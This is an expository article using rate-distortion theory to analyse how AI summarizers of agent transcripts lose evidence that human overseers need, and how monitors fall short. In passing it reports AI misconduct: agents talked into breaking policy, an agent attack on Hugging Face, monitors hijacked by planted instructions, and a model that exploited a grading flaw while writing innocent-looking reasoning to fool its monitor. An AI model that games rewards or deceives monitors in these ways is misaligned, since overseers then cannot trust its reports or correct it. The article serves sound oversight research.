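# What counts as acceptable loss when AI models summarize evidence for human overseers

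## Why reviewers read summaries, and how loss is measured

AI agents are language models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each run leaves a record, which is the full transcript or log of what the agent did. The people answerable for an agent use its records to check how it reached its result and whether it did anything without permission. Many records are now too long for anyone to read, so developers and evaluators have a second model, the summarizer, condense them. A person, the reviewer, then reads the summary and decides whether to act. Summarizing loses some of the record's content. Information theory provides terms for describing how much is lost, and a limit on how short a summary can be for a given amount of loss.

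*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a transcript-analysis tool from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation runs that produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens (word fragments). The run it analyses came to almost 13 million tokens, which would take roughly 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers do not have more time to read when runs produce more text.

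Overseers can avoid reading the record by looking only at the score. Most tests of agents report whether the agent passed or failed, which is a one-bit summary. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this summary leaves out what an overseer most needs. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same grade as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. On a simulated airline help desk, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored roughly the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

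A model that reads another model's record may be unreliable in the same ways as the model that produced it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed stretch of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This argument works well for a summarizer with a definite question to answer, but less well for one told only to describe what happened.

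### From the agent to the decision

Information can be lost at four points: when the agent's work is logged, when the summarizer selects what to include from the record, when it writes the summary, and when the reviewer reads the summary to make a decision.

The first stage is logging, in which software around the agent records some of what happens. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into the inputs (instructions, tools, system prompt), the execution (every model output, tool call and response from the environment) and the outputs (the final submission and its grading). Even the inputs can be hard to recover, because they come from the test, the code around the model and the company that supplies the model. Logs can also miss ordinary details. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, a reviewer could see that one agent had opened a file written by another, but tracing what the reading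 agent took from it would have required better logging of file versions and of what each read returned.

Selection determines which records, and which parts of them, the summarizer receives. Sometimes a default setting makes the selection. If the user doesn't specify an attempt at a task, Transect picks the earliest successful one, if there is one. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this default favours successes. The component that divides a run into phases works, by default, from message excerpts of at most 300 characters. Search terms can also select records, and they can miss relevant ones. To find out how often models had refused to carry out cybersecurity exercises, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading by hand then turned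 up clear refusals in other words, with phrasing that varied between model generations. A summarizer that received only the matches could not have mentioned the other refusals.

Loss can occur when the summarizer writes the summary, because it leaves things out or gets them wrong. It can also occur when the reviewer reads the summary, because they may pass over the crucial line or fail to connect it with another line forty pages later. Pilditch and colleagues add that a model used to help with reading produces more text to interpret.

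These losses compound across the four stages. If each stage preserved 90 percent of the serious acts that reached it, reviewers would act on about 66 percent of the total. A test that compares summaries with records measures only the writing stage, so the overall result can be poor even when the test result is good.

### Omissions, false statements and loss that can be undone

A summary can omit something in the record or include something the record does not support. Both happen in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, mentions one AI reader that missed a large amount of data and another that made up differences between two datasets.

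Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because a reader can only suspect and check what is on the page. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an analyst searching logs for agents that deleted a database. Such events are rare, so a person can easily review the few alarms and discard the false ones, and the analyst should focus on not missing any. A false statement can also have the effect of an omission, as when a summarizer wrongly writes that an agent stayed within its permissions and the reviewer moves on.

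It also matters whether anyone can undo the loss. A reviewer with doubts can check the full record if the organisation keeps it and each statement in the summary has a source link (a pointer to the place in the record that supports it). Pilditch and colleagues built Transect this way, linking every label to the turns behind it. They also advise keeping the original transcripts, since rerunning the models may produce different labels. None of this helps if the software never logged an event or someone has deleted the record.

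Source links help reviewers catch false statements more than omissions, because a link has to be attached to a statement, and the summary has no statement about a fact it omits. Reviewers could find the omitted fact in the full record, but they would need a reason to open it.

### Rate, distortion and the function that connects them

Claude Shannon developed the theory of lossy compression, which shortens a message by allowing some error. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026), an introduction for beginners, traces the theory to Shannon's 1948 paper and to a 1959 theorem that made it precise.

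The *rate* is how much information the summary may contain, in bits or tokens per record. A summarizer that must choose among eight standard phrases has a rate of 3 bits per record, because log₂ 8 = 3. The *distortion* measures how bad it is to have this summary in place of this record. If X is what actually happened and X̂ is what the receiver believes happened, a distortion function d(x, x̂) assigns a number to each pair of values. The simplest, Hamming distortion, is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ.

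Krishnamachari starts with two tosses of a fair coin, written as two bits. The sender may pass on only one bit and sends the first, which the receiver uses for both tosses. The rate is half a bit per toss. The first toss is always right and the second is wrong half the time, so the average distortion is 1/4.

Two more quantities are necessary before the general result. *Entropy*, H(X), measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p it is

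H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. *Mutual information* is the amount by which seeing X̂ reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂).

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing X̂. The mutual information equals H(X) if X̂ completely determines X, and zero if the two are independent.

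The *rate-distortion function* R(D) is the smallest rate at which an average distortion of D can be reached. In symbols,

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all rules p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

A rule p(x̂ | x) gives the probability of each reconstruction for each thing that might have happened, and E stands for the average. The formula minimizes the mutual information between X and X̂ over all rules whose average distortion stays within the budget D. The budget already guarantees the quality, and anything X̂ reveals about X has to pass through the summary, so the minimum is the least information the summary must carry to stay within the budget.

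Shannon proved that codes meeting the distortion limit exist at any rate above this minimum, R(D), and that none exist below it. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, have since proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their version assumes a finite set of symbols, bounded distortion, and independent draws from a known distribution. The assumptions of independence and a known distribution will not fit records of a new agent very well, so for oversight R(D) is more useful as a way of thinking than as a number to look up.

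The curve falls as the tolerated distortion rises, and it is convex, so the first bits of a summary reduce distortion more than later ones. It reaches zero at the distortion of the best constant answer. Yan and colleagues give the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, where mistaking a 0 for a 1 counts as a distortion of 2 and mistaking a 1 for a 0 counts as 3. Always answering 1 gives an average distortion of 0.6, and always answering 0 gives 2.1, so a receiver can achieve 0.6 without any message. Getting below 0.6 requires information. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains that zero distortion at zero rate is possible only if the source never varies.

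For a fair coin under Hamming distortion, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = 1 − H(D). At a distortion of 1/4, that gives about 0.19 bits per toss, well under the 0.5 used by the two-toss code. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Rate-distortion theory* instead fix the rate and compare the error. Someone sees 100 random bits, may write down 50, and must later guess all 100. Copying half and guessing the rest gets 25 percent wrong. The theoretical optimum is about 11 percent, which is surprising because the bits are independent. The improvement comes from encoding long sequences jointly instead of bit by bit.

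A human reviewer cannot benefit from all of that improvement. In ordinary compression, a decoder turns the code back into something usable, so it doesn't matter what the code looks like. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, point out that a summary has no decoding step. People read the short text itself, so its content matters as well as its length.

There is a further difficulty, which is that D is an average. A summarizer can keep within an average budget by doing well on thousands of dull records and badly on the one that mattered. Krishnamachari sets out a stricter requirement, that the distortion of a block of n symbols exceed D with probability at most ε. The rate this takes is approximately

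R(D) + √(V(D)/n) · Q⁻¹(ε),

where V(D) measures how unevenly hard the symbols are to compress and Q⁻¹(ε), from the normal distribution, grows as ε shrinks. Short blocks and strict guarantees both cost extra bits. Even so, the guarantee concerns the whole block, and it protects a rare item inside the block only if the distortion function prices that item highly.

### Ten thousand records

Suppose an organisation holds 10,000 records of agent runs, and 100 of them contain a serious unauthorized act, such as using someone else's password to get into a system. Nobody knows which 100. Reading one record in full counts as a loss of 1 unit and always reveals the act if there is one. Missing a serious act counts as a loss of 1,000 units.

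| | Reviewer reads the record | Reviewer leaves it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Record contains a serious act | 1 | 1,000 |
| Record contains none | 1 | 0 |

The total loss is 10,000 units if reviewers read everything and 100,000 if they read nothing. A summarizer that pointed to exactly the right 100 records would reduce it to 100, plus the loss from producing and reading the summaries. Compared with reading everything, relying on bad summaries could therefore add much more loss than good ones could save.

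Even a short summary has room to identify which records contain a serious act, but getting that information into the summary is difficult. If each record has an independent 1-in-100 chance of containing such an act, the uncertainty about it is H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. For all 10,000 records, that comes to roughly 808 bits, about the size of 100 characters of plain text.

Under Hamming distortion, which counts one point for each wrong verdict, a summarizer that reports "nothing serious" for every record is wrong in 1 percent of cases, at a rate of zero. An evaluator could truthfully describe it as 99 percent accurate, but a reviewer who relied on it would miss all 100 serious acts and incur the full loss of 100,000 units. If the distortion function instead uses the losses in the table, leaving every record closed loses an average of 10 units per record and reading every record loses 1.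 Changing only the distortion function therefore changes the best constant answer from "nothing serious" to "read".

*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) separates three levels of communication problem: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether they affect conduct in the desired way. Counting wrong verdicts, or facts missing from a summary, addresses only the first two. The reviewer's job belongs to the third, and a good score at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. Which distortion measure tracks what a reviewer needs to know closely enough to be used for judging summaries?

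Even with the right measure, a reviewer who opens only the records that the summaries flag will leave thousands closed. This unread remainder, the records and parts of records that no person opens, may contain no serious acts or dozens of them. The reviewer can't use the summaries to find out which, because the summaries determined what went unread. How can the organisation put an upper limit on the number of serious acts it has missed, using far fewer than the 10,000 units that reading everything would take?

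## Theory: measuring loss by the reviewer's decision

The rate-distortion function is defined only once someone has chosen a distortion function, which measures loss. Shannon's theorem holds for any choice. Counting errors is the obvious choice for coin tosses, but several measures look reasonable for a reviewer who must decide whether an agent did something serious, and they rank summaries differently.

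### A rate-distortion function for summaries

Arda and Yener adapted the theory to text. From here on, let X be the record, S the summary and ℓ(X) the length of the record. Their rate is the summary's length as a fraction of the record's length, so a rate of 0.1 means a summary one tenth as long. The *summarizer rate-distortion function* is

R_S(D) = min I(S; X | ℓ(X)) / L̄, over all rules p(s | x) with E[d(S, X)] ≤ D,

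where L̄ is the average length of a record. The mutual information is conditional on length, so it leaves out whatever the length alone reveals about the record. Dividing by L̄ turns it into an amount per symbol. Arda and Yener prove that a summarizer with average distortion D needs a rate of at least R_S(D), apart from a correction that vanishes over many records. The reason is simple: only so many strings of a given length exist, so short summaries cannot tell many different records apart.

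Their example has four equally likely texts and four permitted summaries, with these distortions:

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0001 | Text 0011 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A summarizer's rate is the length of the longest summary it may write divided by the length of the text. At a rate of 0.25, it can write only one symbol. Its best option is to write 0 for the text 0000 and 1 for the other three texts, which gives an average distortion of 0.75. At a rate of 0.5, it can also use 00, and the distortion falls to 0.25. At 0.75, every text gets its own summary and the distortion is zero. The theoretical bound on the rate is lower. At zero distortion it is 0.5, because identifying one of four equally likely texts takes two bits and each text is four symbols long.

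Arda and Yener chose the loss values for illustration, and their theory gives no reason why writing 1 for the text 0000 should count as a loss of 5. The best summarizer depends on these values. If writing 1 for the text 0111 counted as a loss of 20 instead of 2, the best one-symbol summarizer would write 0 for that text.

For real text, they needed a measure of distortion that a computer could calculate. They took 11,490 news articles from a collection of about 300,000 and used a language model to convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. Distortion was the squared distance between the embedding of the article and that of the summary. They assumed that the embeddings follow a normal distribution, computed an approximate bound, and compared three summarizers with it. Two models trained on the same collection performed about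 equally well, and a third, trained on a different dataset, did worse. The bound was plausible except at low distortion, where it rises to infinity even though a summarizer that copies the whole article has zero distortion at a rate of 1.

Arda and Yener take the third model's weaker result as confirmation that squared distance is a reliable measure. This is weak evidence that the measure is suitable for oversight, because it could correctly give a worse score to a summarizer with the wrong training and still barely change when a summary omits one line about a deleted backup. Arda and Yener also say that the best way to measure similarity between a text and its summary is still an active research topic, and that researchers usually judge candidate measures by how well they agree with human ratings.

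In *Beyond Transmitting Bits*, a tutorial on communication that serves a task, Gündüz, Qin and colleagues (2022) also see the difficulty as finding a distortion measure. Once there is a measure, the problem belongs to information theory, but finding one for natural language may be extremely difficult or even impossible. They recall that Shannon faced this problem with speech. He suggested measuring how often listeners misinterpret words, and thought enough experiments could determine the right measure. The corresponding experiment for summaries would count how often reviewers make the wrong decision.

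### Four measures

*Text similarity* compares the summary with the record as a whole. With e(·) for the embedding, Arda and Yener's version is

d(x, s) = ‖e(x) − e(s)‖².

Standard distortion measures need no list of facts and no knowledge of what the reader will do. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, criticize these measures for not taking the task into account. For example, an image classifier can tolerate a lot of noise in the pixels as long as the object stays recognizable, but a measure of pixel error will count that noise as a serious loss.

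*Fact coverage* starts from a fixed list of n facts in the record. If the summary states k of them, the distortion is

d(x, s) = 1 − k/n.

*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) uses a similar measure, the percentage of questions that a summary leaves unanswered. Plotting this percentage against summary length gives a curve for each summarizer, which makes it possible to compare summarizers at every length. Coverage is easy to understand and reproduce, and experimenters have measured it on real summaries.

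*Log loss* concerns the oversight variable Y, the fact that the reviewer needs to learn, such as whether the agent acted without permission. After reading the summary, the reviewer assigns a probability q(y | s) to each possible answer. The distortion is

d(y, s) = log₂ (1 / q(y | s)),

where y is the true answer. It is zero for a reviewer who is certain and right, and it grows without limit as the true answer's probability approaches zero. If the reviewer's probabilities are correct, the average log loss equals H(Y | S), the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 to look for the S that maximizes

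I(S; Y) − β I(S; X),

a method they called the *information bottleneck*. The summary should reveal as much as possible about the answer and as little as possible about the rest of the record, with β as the price of each bit it carries. Gündüz and colleagues show that this is a rate-distortion problem with log loss as the distortion.

*Decision loss* is the extra cost of deciding from the summary instead of from the full record. Let a(s) be the action that the reviewer takes after reading the summary, a(x) the action of someone who already knows what the record contains, and c(a, y) the cost of an action when the true answer is y. Then

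d(x, y, s) = c(a(s), y) − c(a(x), y).

Its drawback is that someone must specify the actions and their costs before anyone can calculate it.

### Forty-nine facts against five

Consider a record with 50 facts, one of which is that the agent deleted a backup without permission. A long summary includes every fact except the deletion. A short summary includes only five facts, one of which is the deletion. As in the earlier example, opening a record carries a penalty of 1 unit and missing a serious act carries a penalty of 1,000. Suppose the long summary leaves its reader thinking there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that the record contains a serious act, and the short one leaves its reader 99 percent sure that it does.

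| | Long summary, no deletion | Short summary, with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated | 49 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Distortion by fact coverage | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Log loss | 11 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Reviewer's action | leaves the record closed | opens the record |
| Cost | 1,000 | 1 |
| Decision loss | 999 | 0 |

The long summary ranks far ahead on fact coverage but far behind on decision loss. It would probably also rank ahead on text similarity, since it shares nearly all its content with the record.

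Weighting the facts can fix a coverage measure if someone knows beforehand which facts matter and if each matters by itself. If the deletion counts 1,000 and every other fact counts 1, the long summary loses about 95 percent of the total weight and the short one about 4 percent, which ranks them correctly. But an agent might open a file of passwords at step 40 and log in as an administrator at step 900. Each fact may be innocent alone, but together they show that the agent used a stolen password, and weights on single facts can't capture that. Gündüz and colleagues make a similar point about measures that add up errors word by word or pixel by pixel, which may not preserve the meaning of the whole.

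Log loss gave the right ranking here without anyone having to specify how bad each kind of error is, but because it ignores those differences, it can also give the wrong one. Of the 10,000 records, 100 contain a serious act. A sparing summarizer flags 90 records, all of which contain a serious act, and misses the other 10. A generous summarizer flags 1,000 records, including all 100 with a serious act. Uncertainty about the collection is 808 bits before any summary. The sparing summarizer reduces it to 114 bits and the generous one only to 469, so the sparing one ranks higher under log loss.

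The generous summarizer does better when loss is measured by the reviewer's decision. Its reader opens 1,000 records, misses nothing and incurs a loss of 1,000 units. The sparing summarizer's reader has 9,910 unflagged records with 10 serious acts among them. If the reader leaves those records closed, the total loss is 10,090 units. Opening them all brings it to 10,000, the same as reading everything without a summarizer. False alarms leave more uncertainty than a few missed acts, but they take little work to resolve, while the missed acts do great harm. Log loss doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on how improbable the true answer seemed and takes no account of an error's consequences.

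Decision loss is therefore preferable when an organisation can state its decision and how serious each possible error would be. Log loss is a reasonable substitute when it knows the question but not how serious the errors would be. Coverage and similarity are easier to compute, but a reviewer can still make the wrong decision from a summary that scores well on either.

### When the summarizer cannot see the answer

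Both log loss and decision loss depend on Y, but the summarizer has access only to the record. The order of events is

Y → X → Ŷ.

The truth Y leaves traces in the record X, and from a summary of X the reviewer reaches a conclusion Ŷ. The arrows mean that Ŷ can depend on Y only through the record. The smallest rate that keeps the average loss within D is

R_X(D) = min I(X; Ŷ), over all rules p(ŷ | x) with E[d(Y, Ŷ)] ≤ D.

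This is the *indirect* or *remote* rate-distortion function. It looks harder than the ordinary one, because the distortion involves a variable that the summarizer never observes. Dobrushin and Tsybakov showed in 1962 that it reduces to the ordinary problem, and Witsenhausen returned to such problems in 1980. The step is to take the average in two stages, first over the possible truths for a given record and then over records:

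E[d(Y, Ŷ)] = Σ p(x) p(ŷ | x) [ Σ p(y | x) d(y, ŷ) ].

The outer sum runs over x and ŷ, and the inner sum over y. The inner sum depends only on the record and the conclusion, so it can serve as a new distortion function:

d̂(x, ŷ) = E[d(Y, ŷ) | X = x].

The average of d̂ equals the average of the original distortion d. Minimizing I(X; Ŷ) with d̂ in place of d is an ordinary rate-distortion problem for the record that no longer involves the unseen variable.

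In the running example, let r be the probability, given the record, that it contains a serious act. Leaving the record closed has an expected cost of 1,000r and opening it has a cost of 1, so d̂ is to open the record when r is above 0.1 percent. At r = 0.5 percent, the expected cost of leaving it closed is 5, so the reviewer should open it even though it is almost certainly innocent. The record's contents, however long, affect this decision only by changing r.

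If the record settles the question, r is always 0 or 1, and an exact yes-or-no answer takes H(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per record on average. For a binary answer with probability q of "yes", the ordinary rate-distortion function under Hamming distortion is H(q) − H(D) for D ≤ min(q, 1 − q). Allowing one wrong verdict per thousand records reduces the rate to about 0.069 bits, and allowing one per hundred reduces it to zero.

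Dobrushin and Tsybakov's version, as Gündüz and colleagues present it, also allows a random disturbance after the message arrives. This can represent a reviewer who sometimes overlooks what the summary states. Suppose reviewers overlook one flag in ten. For a record that certainly contains a serious act, even a correct flag then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 units instead of 1. Halving the share of overlooked flags would reduce the expected loss by about 50 units for each such record, even if the summarizer's findings stayed the same.

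One incident may also appear in several records, each with its own summarizer. Information theorists call this the CEO problem. A chief executive wants to learn one fact, and several agents who cannot confer each send a short report on a different noisy observation. Gündüz and colleagues describe the general case as unsolved, although solutions exist for some sources and distortion measures.

### Sending a verdict or a condensed record

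A summarizer can shorten the record and leave the judgement to the reviewer, or it can judge the record itself and send only its verdict. Enttsel and Corlay (2026), in *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding*, compare the same two strategies for cameras that send images to a remote classifier. They call them compress-and-estimate and estimate-and-compress. In the terms used here, their inequality is

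R_Y(D) ≤ R_X(D) ≤ min { R_condense(D), R_verdict(D) }.

The rate on the left would suffice for a summarizer with direct access to the truth. The rate in the middle is the best possible for a summarizer with access only to the record. The rates on the right are those of the two practical strategies, and in general neither reaches the optimum.

The left-hand rate is attainable when the record determines the truth, so that H(Y | X) = 0. Enttsel and Corlay warn that researchers often assume this without checking. In their counterexample, a fair coin sets a signal to −1 or +1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. The two cases overlap, so even the best guess from the noisy signal is wrong about 16 percent of the time, however high the rate. An agent's record likewise fails to determine the truth if the agent got permission to delete a file in a conversation that nobody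 logged.

Condensing the whole record when the question is known wastes space on material that doesn't affect the answer. Enttsel and Corlay find this optimal only in the degenerate case where the receiver wants the whole observation. It is still useful when nobody knows the task at the time of compression, and reviewers do think of new questions after the summaries are written.

Sending a verdict fails in a different way, which depends on how often the model is right. On images of handwritten digits, Enttsel and Corlay's classifier was correct 99.2 percent of the time, and compressing its verdicts came close to the absolute lower bound. On two harder image collections, the classifiers were right about three-quarters of the time, and designing the compression around the true label worked better than treating the classifier's verdict as the truth. Sending a label drawn at random according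 to the classifier's probabilities did even better on one of these collections when the permitted error was between 26 and 40 percent, but it did badly on the other except in a narrow range. The mixed result fits earlier theoretical work that Enttsel and Corlay cite, in which the best code for classification uses the model's uncertainty and not just its most likely answer.

The running example shows how expensive it can be to discard that uncertainty. Reading a record in full always reveals the act there, so any remaining doubt belongs to the summarizer. Suppose it sorts the 10,000 records as follows, and that its probabilities are correct:

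| What the summarizer finds | Records | Chance of a serious act | Expected serious acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| Something odd | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Nothing odd | 7,910 | 0% | 0 |

If the summarizer reports only the more likely answer, it writes "nothing serious" on 9,910 records, including the 2,000 odd ones. Each of those verdicts is very probably true, but as with the sparing summarizer, the reviewer's best option is to open every record, which uses 10,000 units. If it reports the probabilities, the reviewer opens the 90 clear cases and the 2,000 odd ones, uses 2,090 units and misses nothing. Reporting the probabilities raises the rate from about 0.07 to 0.79 bits per record, still less than the one bit a yes-or-no symbol can carry.

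A verdict can do equally well if it answers the reviewer's actual question. A summarizer given the costs could label the same 2,090 records "open" and the rest "leave closed", using about 0.74 bits per record. But the labels are less useful if the costs change. If reviewers become scarce and opening a record costs 10 units, the odd records are no longer worth opening, since each carries an expected loss of only 5. The reviewer would need the probabilities to drop those 2,000 records and keep the other 90, because all 2,090 have the same label.

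Stated probabilities help only if they are accurate. If a summarizer reported 0.05 percent for the odd records, the reviewer would leave all 2,000 closed and miss about 10 serious acts.

There is also a case for sending some of the facts, because reviewers often know things that the summarizer does not, for example that the backup was due for deletion that day. Gündüz and colleagues treat such knowledge as *side information*. When the receiver has it, the rate needed for a given distortion can fall even if the sender does not know its content, provided the sender knows how it relates to the source. A bare verdict gives the reviewer nothing to combine with that knowledge. With a probability and the one or two facts behind it, an informed reviewer could clear some of the 2,000 odd records without opening them. This is a reason to combine the two pure strategies in the summary, with a source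 link for each fact.

### What the text lacks and what the reader misses

A reviewer may decide badly because the summary lacks the necessary information, or because the information is there and the reviewer does not extract it. Log loss separates the two exactly. If p(y | s) is the correct probability given the summary and q(y | s) is the one the reviewer holds, then

average log loss = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y | S) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

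H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains even with the full record, for instance because the software never logged an event. I(X; Y | S) is the information about the answer that the record adds to the summary, so it measures what the summarizer dropped. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra log loss from believing q when p is correct. It is zero when the reader draws exactly the right conclusion from the text.

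Decision loss can be split the same way. In the example with stated probabilities, an ideal reader loses 2,090 units, while someone who already knew the contents of every record would lose 100. The difference of 1,990 comes from information missing from the summaries. If the actual reviewer takes "0.5 percent" to mean negligible and opens only the 90 clear cases, they miss 10 acts and the loss is 10,090 units. The additional 8,000 comes from how the reviewer read the summaries, and a more informative summary might not reduce it.

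Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, develop such a split for monitors, which are models that read another model's reasoning and look for misconduct such as cheating on tests. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning with the best possible one that sees only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

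0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I),

where I is the information that the reasoning provides about the misconduct beyond what the prompt reveals. If the text contains no such information, no reader can gain anything from it, however capable. The proof does not depend on the text being a chain of reasoning, so the bound applies to summaries too.

The bound is very loose for rare acts. With one serious act per hundred records, I is at most 0.056 nats (0.081 bits), so the bound on the gain in accuracy is as high as 33 percentage points. The actual maximum is 1 point, because a monitor that always answers "nothing serious" is already right 99 percent of the time. Accuracy is the wrong scale here for the same reason that Hamming distortion was.

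Anwar and colleagues then bound how far a real monitor can fall short of the ideal reader of the same text. They divide this shortfall into an *information gap* and an *elicitation error*. Despite its name, the information gap comes from the monitor's poor model of how the writer's reasoning leads to its output. Elicitation error arises when the monitor could predict the output but would still misjudge whether it counts as misconduct. A monitor that shares the writer's model has no information gap by construction, while a more capable monitor or more computation can reduce elicitation error. For current models, they expect elicitation error to be the larger part, and they cite monitors that were distracted by misleading justifications or hijacked by instructions planted in the text.

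How much information the text contains also depends on its writer. In one experiment, a model was trained on hard mathematics problems with a grading flaw that gave any negative answer full marks. Training also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give a negative answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that carries information about the final answer reduced both the exploitation of the flaw and the deception.

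An organisation can estimate which part of the shortfall is larger by giving the same summaries to ordinary reviewers and to a careful expert with plenty of time. If the expert decides correctly and the reviewers do not, the information was in the summary, and better layout, training or more reading time may help. If the expert also fails but the full record would have settled the matter, the summarizer probably left out something the decision required.

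## Theory: rare events, unasked questions and summarizers with their own aims

Measuring loss by the reviewer's decision still relies on assumptions that may not hold in oversight. The budget D limits average loss, but the most serious acts are rare and may barely affect an average. The summarizer must have the reviewer's question before it writes. The theory also treats the summarizer as neutral, but training may bias a language model towards some conclusions.

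### An error limit that a constant report can meet

As the previous section showed, the rate needed for a yes-or-no answer, H(p) − H(D), falls to zero once the permitted share of errors D reaches p, the probability of a rare "yes". In the running example, a summarizer that always reports "nothing serious" therefore meets a 1 percent error limit while missing every serious act. Such a limit becomes weaker as serious acts become rarer. If only one record in 10,000 contained a serious act, the same constant report would meet even a 99.9 percent accuracy requirement.

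Other distortion measures have the same loophole, because the rate always reaches zero at the average loss of the best constant report. Mahmood and Wagner (2021), in *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion*, write that loss as

min over k of Σ p(j) ρ(j, k),

where p(j) is the probability that j is true, ρ(j, k) is the loss from reporting k when j is true, and the sum runs over j. Anyone who sets an average limit can work out this number first, and if the limit is no lower, it doesn't require a summary at all.

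A limit somewhat below the threshold can still leave many serious acts unreported. Suppose the organisation allows 0.5 percent wrong verdicts, which takes 0.035 bits per record, or 354 bits for the collection. The shortest code at that limit flags about 50 records, nearly all correctly, and misses the other 50 serious acts. Almost all the allowed errors are missed acts because leaving out a flag saves bits and adding a false one does not.

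### Cost weights, tail limits and worst-case limits

One repair is to weight the errors by their cost. With the costs of the running example, the best constant report is "read", at 1 unit per record. An average limit below 1 unit then requires real information. At a limit of 0.1 units, the cheapest code flags 1,000 records, including all 100 with a serious act, so it is the generous summarizer from the earlier comparison. It needs slightly fewer bits than the code that minimizes wrong verdicts:

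| | Code for at most 0.5% wrong verdicts | Code for at most 0.1 units per record |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for 10,000 records | 354 | 339 |
| Records flagged | about 50 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | fewer than 1 | 900 |
| Serious acts missed | about 50 | 0 |
| Loss if the reviewer opens only flagged records | about 49,800 | 1,000 |

Someone has to set the weights for missed acts, and these must grow as the acts become rarer. Reading no records produces less loss than reading all of them whenever the loss from a missed act, multiplied by the frequency of such acts, is below the loss from reading one record. At one act per 100 records, the weight must exceed 100 to justify reading them all. At one per 10,000, even a weight of 1,000 is too small, and a summarizer that wrote "nothing serious" on every record would meet the limit of 0.1 units exactly. The organisation therefore needs a rough idea of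 how common serious acts are, which is part of what it wanted to learn from the summaries.

A tail limit instead caps the probability of a large loss, as Krishnamachari's stricter requirement does for a block. The cap can apply to each record or to the whole collection. If no more than 1 percent of records may lose over 100 units, the constant report passes again, because exactly 1 percent of records lose 1,000. A cap on the whole collection is much more demanding. If the chance of missing one or more of the 100 acts must stay below 5 percent, and misses are independent, the summarizer may miss each act with a probability of at most 0.05 percent. If the 5 percent cap applies only to missing more than five acts, that limit rises to about 2.6 percent.

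Independence is doubtful here, since a summarizer that fails to recognize one kind of act will probably fail on every instance of it. If each batch contains 100 acts, a summarizer that misses each act independently with a probability of 1 percent will miss one per batch on average. So will a summarizer that misses nothing in 99 batches out of 100 and everything in the remaining one. The first misses something in 63 percent of batches, but almost never more than five acts. An organisation that can absorb a few misses in a batch but not a hundred should prefer the first. To set a tail limit, it has to choose a number of misses and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. To verify that a summarizer meets the limit, it has to know how errors cluster, which can't be determined from an average error rate.

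Under a worst-case limit, the distortion must stay within d for every possible input. Mahmood and Wagner study codes that meet this limit, called *d-semifaithful* codes. The guarantee requires few extra bits. According to earlier results they cite, the excess over the rate-distortion function shrinks roughly as (ln n)/n for a block of n symbols. But the distortion is still an average over the block, so a limit of 1 percent on a batch of 10,000 verdicts permits 100 wrong ones, all of which may be missed acts.

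Protecting each record separately means giving a missed act an infinite weight. The summarizer has only the probability r that a given record contains a serious act, so under an infinite penalty the reviewer must open every record for which r is above zero. In the earlier example of stated probabilities, 7,910 records had an r of exactly zero, which simplified the arithmetic but is unrealistic. If r were one in a million for each of them, a strict worst-case limit would require the reviewer to open all 7,910, although together they would contain an expected 0.008 serious acts. Such a limit is reasonable for facts that a program can check exactly, such as whether the record contains a delete command, but too strict for judgements about whether the agent had permission.

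### Questions nobody has asked yet

All these limits require a known question. Reviewers who asked only about unauthorized access may find out a week later that they also needed to know what the agent spent. The *data-processing inequality* gives a limit that applies to any question. If the summary S depends on the truth Y only through the record X, then

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; X).

The proof expands the information that X and S together provide about Y in two ways:

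I(Y; X) + I(Y; S | X) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; X | S).

The second term on the left is zero because the summary adds no information about Y to what is in the record. The last term is the earlier measure of what the summarizer dropped. It cannot be negative, which gives the inequality.

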